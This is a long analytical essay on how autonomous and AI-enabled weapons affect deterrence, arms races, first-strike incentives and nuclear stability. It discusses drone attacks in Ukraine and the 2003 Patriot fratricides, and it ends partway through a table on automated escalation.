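Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks theorists have overrated costly signals. According to Stanford's account of her research, she argues that a country could change an adversary's behaviour just by possessing armed drones. Her argument supports the view that possession matters, and does so more directly than most of the theory.

Her reasoning starts from the length of modern wars. A government that sends troops shows that it is willing to start fighting, but its voters may lose patience once soldiers die. A government with drones can threaten to keep going. In her 2014 essay she worded the threat as "I can send drones at you, all day long, with no risk to me". She noted that an MQ-9 Reaper cost about $12 million, roughly a tenth of the price of a crewed F-22 fighter, and that keeping one American soldier in Afghanistan for a year cost $2.1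 million. She later argued that drones make punishment precise and nearly certain, which may affect an adversary more than a heavier but less certain punishment. In the sum from the first section, the harm (H) is modest but the chance of suffering it (q) is close to one.

Zegart tested part of this argument by surveying 259 experienced foreign military officers who took courses at the U.S. National Defense University and Naval War College between 2015 and 2017. They ranked considerations by importance on a seven-point scale. In *Cheap fights, credible threats*, she reports that the officers found costly signals less credible than theorists assume, and that states can use drones to demonstrate resolve in new ways.

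The survey's advantage is that it questioned professionals, whereas many such studies rely on students or the general public. But the officers were judging threats in a classroom, and none of them had to decide whether to give in to one. They also came from countries that send officers to study in the United States, so the sample probably included few of the people American drones are supposed to deter.

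Zegart was writing about the next generation of drones, essentially fighter jets without pilots, which were still in development, and not about the drones that armies now buy in the greatest numbers. She left out small quadcopters and existing models such as the Reaper. Her claim is also about states with armed drones facing opponents without them. When she wrote, nine countries had used armed drones in combat and at least 20 more were developing them. Drones have since spread widely, and she herself predicted that their use would push others to develop countermeasures. When the article appeared, she was a director of Kratos, a company that makes combat drones, so a second survey by someone else would be valuable.

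Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto reached a different conclusion about the drones of the past two decades. According to the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), they found armed drones highly effective at changing the costs and benefits that terrorists face. But they judged drones poor at coercing terrorists, because drones make it harder to send clear and credible threats and to give assurances of restraint. A man who hears a drone overhead every day knows that it can kill him, but he may not know what he would have to do to make it leave. A blockade that sometimes attacks ships outside its line has the same weakness.

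The case for coercion through possession is best when a strong state faces a weak one, and here Zegart agrees with Sterbenz and Trager. It gives little support to the hope that AI weapons will keep the peace between great powers, since both sides have them. And a strong state that can easily threaten a weak one may use the threat to take something from it as readily as to prevent an attack.

### Handing the threat to a machine

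Autonomous weapons may tie a leader's hands more tightly than a public promise can. The economist Thomas Schelling, who did much to create deterrence theory, compared a nuclear crisis to two drivers speeding towards each other, where the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out the window will probably win, because the other driver sees that the first can no longer swerve and must do so himself to prevent a crash. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying one's hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s.

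An enemy may expect a leader who threatens a suicidal nuclear war to back down. Schelling's solution was for the leader to run a risk of losing control, like a climber who moves towards the edge of a cliff while roped to his rival. Handing retaliation to a machine addresses the problem more directly, because fear of suicide would not stop a machine from retaliating. Sacks therefore suggests that a state could show its determination by openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation.

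The nearest thing to a real doomsday machine was the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. By one common account, once someone turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. In this version a person still made the final decision, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, call the system semi-autonomous.

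Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, he writes, the system would alert the General Staff and wait for a response. If none came, it would transfer authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. The evidence includes interviews that two Soviet insiders, Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov, gave in the early 1990s. If the officer in the bunker could refuse, the system ensured that somebody could retaliate but did not make retaliation certain.

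Perimeter could hardly have deterred the United States through fear of an automatic response, because the Soviet government never announced it during the Cold War. It may have been more useful to Soviet leaders themselves, since a leader who is confident that his forces can retaliate after he is dead has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Horowitz similarly argues that the more confident nuclear states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

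The strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that new weapons leave the United States too little time to respond to a first strike, and that it might need an automated response based on AI. Critics reply that an automated system would have no one like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American attack was false.

### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

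Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated threat is more believable than a human one. They asked Britons to imagine that in 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and that President Putin has warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. Everybody first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, then a threat by Putin to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used those weapons. In one form of this threat Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

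In the first group, 800 members of the public, 35 per cent of those given the vague warning thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent of those given the explicit nuclear threat. The explicit threat also reduced support for crossing the line from 54 to 45 per cent. Automation added to these effects, though less consistently across the three groups that Schwartz and Horowitz studied.

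| Group | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Did it raise the expected risk of an accidental launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by about 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Not clearly | Yes |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No, the difference was under 1 point | Yes, support fell by about 9 points | No clear difference |

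In the first experiment, participants read that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz then removed this sentence because a real system might let somebody override the computer. Without that sentence, automation still made the threat more believable to the public, but its effect on their willingness to give in was too small to distinguish from chance.

The MPs are the most interesting group because they are closest to real decisions. They thought Russia about equally likely to use a nuclear weapon under the human threat (38.5 per cent) and the automated one (39.1 per cent), yet they were less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because nobody can bargain with a machine, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The MPs may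 also have thought it would be easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test either explanation.

The threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Explicit nuclear threats made members of the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than the vague warning did. A state that made such threats might win the crisis but face better-armed rivals ten years later. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings are no reason to build such systems, but they worry that some governments will be tempted to.

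In the experiments, Russia made nuclear threats to protect a conquest, so an automated threat that succeeded would have rewarded an invasion. Schwartz and Horowitz leave open whether automation would make conventional threats more credible. An autonomous drone that sinks one patrol boat is much less frightening than a nuclear strike, so people might give in to a small chance of nuclear war but still be willing to lose a boat.

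The scenario also removed the difficulty that runs through Sacks's four cases by telling participants that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the automatic system was on. On a real autonomous weapon, that setting is hard to see and easy to reverse. Unlike a driver who has thrown away his steering wheel, a government that has handed a decision to software can usually take it back, and its enemy knows this. The government could make the decision irreversible by removing the override, but then nobody could stop the weapon if it mistook a fishing boat for a warship.

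## How weapons that have not been fired raise the risk of war

A government that convinces a rival that its autonomous weapons work may frighten the rival out of attacking, but frightened governments also buy more weapons and occasionally attack first. Even unfired weapons may therefore make war more likely. They could start an arms race, reward whoever strikes first, reduce what a government expects to lose in a war, or threaten a rival's nuclear forces.

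### Arms races and the spread of autonomous weapons

Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread widely and set off an arms race. Companies and universities do much of the research behind these weapons for civilian purposes. Carmakers, for instance, want lidar, a laser sensor that gives a self-driving car an all-round view. By 2017 the price of a lidar unit had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars, and arms makers can buy the same units. The software that makes a weapon autonomous is also easy to copy, and spies can steal it over a network.

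Building nuclear weapons still takes an enormous state programme, and governments can limit their spread by watching the few suppliers of the materials. Autonomous weapons leave governments with fewer such points of control. Altmann and Sauer thought that any country already developing armed, remotely piloted drones could obtain autonomous weapons of some military value. The number of such countries rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. Armed groups that do not care whom they hit could make do with cruder versions.

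Altmann and Sauer think that once one leading state deploys the weapons, others will very probably follow, because each government has to guess how far its rivals have got. Even a reluctant government may feel it has to do the same. In 2016 Bob Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would let machines decide only where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. But he added that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to hand over authority to machines.

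Game theorists call this kind of trap a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses one to describe a race to build AI that matches people at every mental task (AGI). If neither country races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture of AGI, partly because they doubt that the other side is certain to race and think that one country's restraint can influence the other's. Their argument is weaker for drones, since several armies are already buying them in bulk.

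In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre denied that there was an AI arms race. He used Michael Wallace's definition, which requires rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast because they are competing. Spending normally grows by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, and in an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

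The Pentagon has since asked for about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone, more than ten times the 2020 estimate for all AI research. This is only a request, and Wallace's test concerns the whole defence budgets of both rivals, so the competition may still not qualify as an arms race. But it is now much harder to argue that the sums are too small to matter.

Scharre thought the competition was dangerous whatever it was called. He described it as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Gas increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides and gave neither a significant military advantage. Scharre worried that competition over speed could have the same result, with each army automating more of its decisions to keep up with the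 other until people can no longer control the fighting.

**Haste.** Armies that fear falling behind may also field weapons before testing them properly. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The Osprey was expensive and carried crews, so its makers had strong reasons to be careful. An army that expects to lose its drones anyway may test them less, although an accident with an armed drone near a border could have worse consequences than a crash.

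It is less clear that arms races cause wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that arms races between established rivals, such as the United States and China, are associated with a markedly higher probability of war. But governments that expect a war also have reason to arm for it, so the correlation probably overstates the effect of the weapons. The paper describes the danger as plausible but uncertain and possibly modest, depending on whether the new weapons favour attackers or defenders, whether the competition goes beyond ordinary modernisation, and whether the race ends in war or in stable deterrence.

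Holding back from AI weapons could also be dangerous. Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) quotes Work's warning that if American technical superiority eroded too far, it would undermine deterrence and contribute to crisis instability. This is the best argument for staying in the arms race. But if both countries believe they are safe only when ahead, at least one will always feel unsafe.

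### Pressure to strike first

The first section described how a government in a crisis may attack because it fears that the other side is about to. A simple formula shows when this happens. Let F be the loss a government expects if it strikes first, and L the loss it expects if its rival does. If the government puts the chance of a rival attack at p, it expects to lose p × L by waiting. (This assumes that it loses nothing if no attack comes.) Striking first is the smaller loss when

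p > F / L

In the first section's example, F was 40 and L was 100, so the threshold was 40 per cent.

New weapons can change the threshold without changing what either government wants. Suppose that, with their existing forces, two rivals would each lose 50 by striking first and 60 by being struck first. The threshold is 50/60, so each would strike only if it were more than 83 per cent sure that the other would attack. Both then acquire drone swarms that could destroy much of the other's forces in the first hours of a war. A side that strikes first now loses only 30, because fewer enemy weapons survive to hit back, and a side that is struck first loses 90. The threshold falls to 30/90, or 33 per cent.

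If a collision between two patrol boats raised each side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack from 10 to 40 per cent, rivals with the old weapons would do nothing, but rivals with swarms would both have a reason to attack. Each government also knows that the other's threshold for attacking has fallen, which gives it a reason to raise its estimate further. Schelling wrote, in a passage reproduced by the blog Isegoria, that in the worst military confrontation "each side thinks it can win if it gets the jump on the other".

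Altmann and Sauer think that swarms encourage surprise attacks because they risk few of the attacker's soldiers, can be cheap, and can overwhelm defences by arriving from many directions at once. Even drones that carry a few hundred grams of explosive could kill political or military leaders. Altmann and Sauer admit that none of these points is radically new by itself, and that a low price does not make a government more likely to use a weapon.

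Military AI may also give an enemy tempting targets. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) suggests that an attacker might be able to do substantial harm just by striking data centres. If a state runs its drones from a few buildings, a rival might be able to disable thousands of them with a handful of missiles. The state then has a reason to use its drones before it loses the buildings.

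The threshold can also rise. Most small drones hidden in barns and garages across a country would survive a surprise attack. A state that struck first would gain little, so F might be 55 and L 60, which puts the threshold at 92 per cent. On this reckoning, hidden drones that guard a coast make a crisis safer. Large drones parked at a few airfields are more like the multiple-warhead missiles of the Cold War, which were dangerous and easy to destroy. The kind of weapons a government buys and where it keeps them may matter more than whether they are autonomous.

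Autonomy itself matters more when time is short. In 2019 Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons affect arms races and deterrence, concentrating on their greater speed and the loss of human control over choices on the battlefield, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. A government that has a day to investigate an alarm can often find out that it is false, and its estimate of the chance of an attack may fall from 40 per cent back to 5. If a swarm could do most of its damage within an hour, the government might have to act while its estimate was still 40 per cent.

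In his 2026 article, Horowitz extends the argument to nuclear weapons. Leaders may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear use. They might therefore prepare to launch on warning, or authorise lower-ranking commanders to launch without a further order. Either step would make a mistake more likely, and a government could take it years before any war because a rival owns AI weapons, even if the rival has never used them.

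But Horowitz also argues that nuclear planners already assume a conventional war may go badly and leave them little time, so faster weapons may not change their plans much. This is reassuring about countries with long experience of nuclear planning, but less so about a country whose leaders expect an enemy to kill them in the first hour of a war.

The best objection to worrying about first strikes is that countries have rarely started wars because they feared an imminent attack. In "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen" (1995), Dan Reiter found only three such wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green cite Reiter's study in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) and note that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation.

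One reason may be that a government that strikes first takes the blame for the war and may lose allies. If the blame adds 20 to its losses, F rises from 30 to 50 in the example with swarms, and the threshold goes back up from 33 to 56 per cent. Still, the short list includes one of the most destructive wars in history. Governments also made most of those choices with armies that took days or weeks to move, so the record is less reassuring about weapons that could arrive without warning.

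### Cheaper fighting

Drones can also make war more likely by sparing the attacker's soldiers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that national leaders would no longer have to face their soldiers returning home in body bags, which would remove one of the main barriers to war. Altmann and Sauer quote Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who said that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory.

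*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) points out that more wars could outweigh the benefit of fewer deaths in each war.

A model by James Fearon shows why wars might become more likely when fighting costs less. War destroys things, so there should always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. For example, two states, A and B, might dispute oil revenue worth 100. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 15. By fighting, A can expect 60 − 15 = 45, so it will refuse any deal that gives it less. B can expect 40 − 15 = 25, so it would rather let A have up to 75 than fight. Any deal that gives A between 45 and 75 is therefore better for both than war.

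If uncrewed weapons cut the cost of war to 5 for each side, A will hold out for at least 55 and B will give up at most 65. The range of peaceful deals shrinks from 30 points to 10, but if both sides know all the numbers, they should still be able to avoid a war.

The trouble starts when they disagree about who would win. Suppose B thinks that A has only a 45 per cent chance.

| Cost of war to each side | Least A will accept | Most B will give if it puts A's chance at 60 per cent | Most B will give if it puts A's chance at 45 per cent |
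|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 75 | 60 |
| 5 | 55 | 65 | 50 |

If each side would lose 15 by fighting, the two sides can still agree on a deal that gives A between 45 and 60, despite their disagreement. If each would lose only 5, A wants at least 55 and B will give no more than 50, so no deal satisfies both. When the sides have less to lose from war, a smaller mistake about the balance of power is enough to prevent a deal. Autonomous weapons also make such mistakes more likely, because their strength depends on software that a rival cannot see.

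Lower costs of war also make existing divisions of territory less secure. If A has 50 of the 100 points, it has no reason to fight when war costs it 15, because it expects only 45 from a war. When war costs it 5, it expects 55 and can credibly demand more. B would probably give up a few points of territory to avoid fighting, so there might be no war.

The model also helps explain preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. For example, B might be building its own swarms, which will soon cut A's chance of winning from 60 to 30 per cent. If war costs 15, A expects 45 from fighting now, and the best deal it could get later would also give it 45. If war costs 5, A expects 55 from fighting now but could get at most 35 from a later deal. B could promise not to exploit its new strength, but nobody could hold it to that. An arms race in cheap weapons might therefore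 be most dangerous just before the slower side catches up.

Attacks that are hard to trace could further reduce what an attacker risks. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* warns that AI may make it harder to tell where an attack came from. A government that expects to escape blame need not consider retaliation or sanctions when deciding whether to start a fight.

The argument's weakest assumption is that autonomous weapons make war cheaper for both sides. A strong state that attacks a weak one with drones may lose almost nobody. But if both sides have large stocks of drones and missiles, each can wreck the other's ports, factories and power stations, and the war may cost far more than 15. At a cost of 30 each, A would accept as little as 30 and B would give as much as 90, so the range of peaceful deals would be twice as wide as before the new weapons.

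*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that autonomous weapons would make war both more likely and more destructive. In Fearon's model, a war that is more destructive for both sides is easier to avoid, so the two claims are consistent only if leaders expect the destruction to fall mainly on the enemy or on people whose deaths they do not count. Some leaders think that way, especially in states where the families of the dead have little political influence. But the body-bag argument is less relevant to those leaders, because they already had little reason to fear the families' anger.

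Zegart argues that a threat is also more believable when it is cheap to carry out, and a believable threat may make fighting unnecessary. In the model, B therefore concedes more readily, which prevents a war but does not protect B.

### Threats to nuclear retaliation

Autonomous weapons would probably do the most harm if they made nuclear states doubt their ability to retaliate after a first strike. Ellison and colleagues list five ways a state can protect that ability. It can build more weapons than an enemy could destroy, hide them, keep them moving, put them in hardened silos, or let more people order a launch. AI particularly threatens hiding and movement because it is good at finding patterns in large amounts of sensor data.

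**Mobile missiles.** Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their nuclear missiles on trucks so that an enemy won't know exactly where to aim. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making such arsenals easier to destroy, and that AI and robots could track the missiles in real time. They assume that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones would help fill the gaps.

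Horowitz and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres between two satellite passes, and its crew would be using decoys and camouflage. Lieber and Press also assume that the attacker's sensors and data links would work without interference, which is unlikely once a war has started. After finding a truck, the attacker still has to pass on its position and hit it before it moves.

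The attacker must also find nearly all of the missiles at the same time. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile, independent of the others, it would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all of 100 missiles, and on average five would survive. With 20 missiles, its chance of destroying them all would be about 36 per cent. North Korea might therefore worry a great deal about a technology that barely affects Russia.

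A submarine that carries nuclear missiles is safe as long as nobody knows where it is. Horowitz writes that sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. The US Office of Naval Research has run a project to gather ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people do. An uncrewed vessel might then follow a submarine for weeks.

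But the sea is difficult for drones. Radio waves hardly travel through water, and a small vessel has little room for batteries and powerful sensors. Horowitz thinks it is far from clear that such vessels will make the oceans transparent. Even monitoring British and Chinese submarines, which have to go through known passages, would take so many sensors that a navy would have to wait for advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

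These objections make a successful disarming strike look unlikely for now, but they do less to remove the fear of one, because a government planning how it would retaliate has to consider what an enemy may be able to do in ten or twenty years. Ellison and colleagues describe two dangers. The side with the new technology may think that a first strike would work, and the other side may conclude that its rival is preparing one, even if the rival bought the technology for another purpose, such as hunting ordinary submarines.

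Drones unconnected to nuclear weapons could also increase the danger. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green warn that if automation gives one state a large conventional advantage, the weaker state may rely more heavily on its nuclear weapons. If so, the drones that Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped would allow dominance below the nuclear level could lead the weaker state to threaten nuclear war earlier.

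### Confidence and risky uses of AI

Horowitz expects nuclear states that are confident they could retaliate to take fewer risks with AI. They can rely on slow procedures and on people who double-check alarms. A state that doubts it could retaliate may accept a less reliable system because it reacts faster or would still work after an attack had killed its leaders. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation relatively tempting.

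A state has a selfish reason not to threaten its rival's nuclear forces, because doing so can make it less safe. If country A builds drones that can follow country B's submarines, B may respond by automating its warning system, and a false alarm in that system could trigger a nuclear strike that destroys A. This could happen even if A's drones carried no nuclear warheads and never attacked anyone.

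A frightened state might also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. American B-2 bombers have flown with crews for about 40 hours at most, and uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80, according to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green. A country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer keeping some of them in the air, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy. But nobody on board could take control if the radio link failed. In 2011 an American stealth drone came down in Iran, and a similar accident with a nuclear-armed aircraft could start a crisis by itself.

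Russia says it is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. According to Horowitz, it could in theory wait for years near an enemy's coast, though how close Russia is to deploying it is disputed. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green accept that such a weapon might reassure Russian leaders that American missile defences could not stop all of their retaliation, but they expect the benefit to be small because a torpedo can only reach targets near the coast. Poseidon would take more than two days to reach New York from the Barents Sea. If Russia could not recall it, it would keep going even if Russia and the United States agreed to stop fighting in that time.

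AI may also make nuclear forces safer. Detecting a missile launch faster could give leaders more time to think, and a reliable system could reduce the chance that they miss a real attack. Horowitz adds that armed forces like to control their most destructive weapons and do not want systems that fail. He expects the greatest danger early on, when enthusiasm for a new technology exceeds its abilities and people trust it too readily. Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information about autonomous deployments, might reduce some of the fear.

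Horowitz says it is too early to assess empirically how AI affects nuclear stability, but his claim about confidence fits some of what governments have said and done. The United States has a large, well-hidden arsenal, and its officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core of their nuclear system. Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers.

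But nobody can observe a government's confidence directly. An analyst who takes Russia's interest in automation as a sign that it feels insecure cannot then use Russia as evidence that insecurity leads to automation. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may automate because they distrust their own soldiers and want as few people as possible between themselves and a launch. Russia and North Korea fit both explanations. A fairer test would be an autocracy that felt sure of its ability to retaliate, or a democracy that did not. If the secure autocracy automated its nuclear forces anyway, a rival could do little to prevent such automation by leaving that country's submarines alone.

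## What goes wrong when AI weapons are used

An arms race or a hasty first strike can begin before anyone has fired an autonomous weapon, but many critics worry more about what happens when the weapons are used. In their view, the weapons kill nobody until someone activates them, and the harm they then do depends on the target, the surroundings and how closely people supervise them. A drone that hunts tanks across empty farmland endangers few civilians, but in a town the same drone may have to tell an army truck from a delivery van.

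Someone can hold this view and still want the weapons. Semafor reported in June 2026 that the United States was pushing to release fully autonomous weapons, but that a senior special operations officer wanted troops to be "careful" that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". That may be difficult, as Ayeza Areej, a researcher in Islamabad, explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. Engineers can test fixed software against known scenarios and tell commanders where it fails. But some software keeps learning after deployment, and an enemy can mislead it with camouflage and decoys, so the original tests may soon be out of date.

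Two attacks that became public in 2026 show what can happen when people no longer choose the final target. Neither attack used software that was still learning.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* reported that fully autonomous drones had killed people for the first time. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center and had spoken at a conference in Ukraine's London embassy. The Polish article *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (OKO.press, 2026) retells his account. About two years earlier, ten drones flew 3 to 5 kilometres towards the Russian lines near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to "Terminator mode", in which the software looked for people, buildings and vehicles and attacked them. The unit that launched the drones had no further contact with them.

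The evidence is weak. Nobody recorded the attacks. Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy says that several soldiers and a truck had been hit. The unit assumed that the ten drones were responsible, which is risky on a front where many other weapons are in use. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, and he has a commercial interest in Ukrainian drones. The Ukrainian defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), official confirmation is unlikely because Ukraine's position is that it does not field such weapons.

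An attack of this kind probably did happen. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Fedorov was well placed to know, but he may have been talking about the same test. It is also doubtful that this was the first such attack. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, though it did not say whether they had killed anyone.

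According to Kokhanovskyy, the drones killed everything they saw. Few civilians may have been so close to the front, but there could have been wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the laws of war protect. If his account is accurate, their only protection was the choice of where to use the drones.

Attacks like this do not seem to have been routine. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to attack. Newer drones come closer to full autonomy. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) cites a weapons expert who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto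 military targets as they find them. The expert did not say whether anybody approves each strike.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killed two people and wounded nine, including an eight-year-old boy, according to the regional administration's first announcement. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) carried the announcement and did not mention autonomy. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

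Seven weeks after the attack, *The New York Times* reported that the drone had chosen its final target without a pilot. The investigation, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them | A drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without choosing anything |
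| Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which Nvidia recognised in photographs | The drones could run image-recognition software | The reporters photographed the modules in two other drones |
| An unencrypted module held terrain images and code that listed types of object to attack | The software was meant to choose the target | The account of the code comes from Ukrainian investigators |
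| Ukraine had found a similar Russian drone before the attack | Russia was already trying out the design | Whether the earlier drone chose its own target |

The code is the most important piece of evidence because it distinguishes a drone that picks a target from one that only follows a route. The newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Even so, it is very likely that Russia was testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia, and fairly likely that one of them caused these deaths. The evidence for the Ukrainian test is much weaker.

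It is harder to say how much autonomy contributed to the deaths. Operators sent the drone to the petrol station, where the software was supposed to pick out something like a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It had not reached its target, so the deaths were not caused by the software mistaking people for something else. A pilot might have avoided the building, or seen the people and turned away, but might also have hit the tanks and killed more people.

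People had already made the most dangerous choice when they sent an experimental weapon to a petrol station in a city. La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA* reports that, according to local air-defence officials, Russia used petrol pumps, propane tanks and recruitment offices as targets in these tests. Ukraine tested its own autonomous system on fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and Fedorov says that no civilians were harmed. If he is right, the contrast supports the view that harm depends heavily on where people send the weapons.

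Detectors that listen for a drone's radio signals cannot find one that sends none, as Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, warned in a post reproduced in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Zaporizhzhia now has about 390 kilometres of anti-drone netting, and people have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This may save the tanks, but a drone that cannot recognise a tank might dive at something else.

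The investigators could read the code only because nobody had encrypted it. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a link to an operator will leave no video or operator logs, which would make unlawful attacks easier to deny. Homeland Security Newswire lists five people who might share the blame for a strike on the wrong target: the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineer who trained the software and the official who certified it. OKO.press argues that a human operator can shield an army by taking the blame. Without an operator, prosecutors have more reason to look at the commanders and politicians who approved the weapon.

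### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Human supervision does not always stop an AI weapon from attacking the wrong target. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In each case, the software the crew was supervising had misidentified the aircraft.

On 23 March a Patriot near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission. The software had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The crew believed it was about to hit them and had about a minute to act. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew's training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

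On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system showed the jet as an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a preparation, without meaning to activate the weapon, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once they were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. The system had engaged nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of its targets was friendly. The board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with dozens of Patriot units. With millions of opportunities for a mistake, even a very rare fault was likely to kill somebody.

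People can supervise each strike less closely as the number of targets grows. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran, with help from AI-assisted systems, or about one target every 86 seconds. If ten teams had checked the targets in parallel, each could have spent about 14 minutes on a target. That may be enough for a bunker that analysts have watched for months, but not for a vehicle they have just noticed.

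### How two automated forces could set each other off

The Patriot mistakes did not start a new conflict, because the victims were allies who could complain directly. Similar mistakes between two hostile forces could cause accidental escalation, in which a conflict grows through events nobody intended. If both forces respond automatically, the conflict could grow before an officer understands what is happening.

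Suppose two hostile navies each keep a swarm of armed drones over the same strait, and each side's software attacks whenever it detects an attack. A sensor on one side misidentifies a flare as a launch, and that side's software sends one drone. The other side detects a real attack and responds, and the two sides continue responding to each other at ten-second intervals. The result depends on how many drones each side sends for every drone that attacks it.

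| Average number sent in reply to each attacking drone | Total sent after two minutes | Total sent after four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
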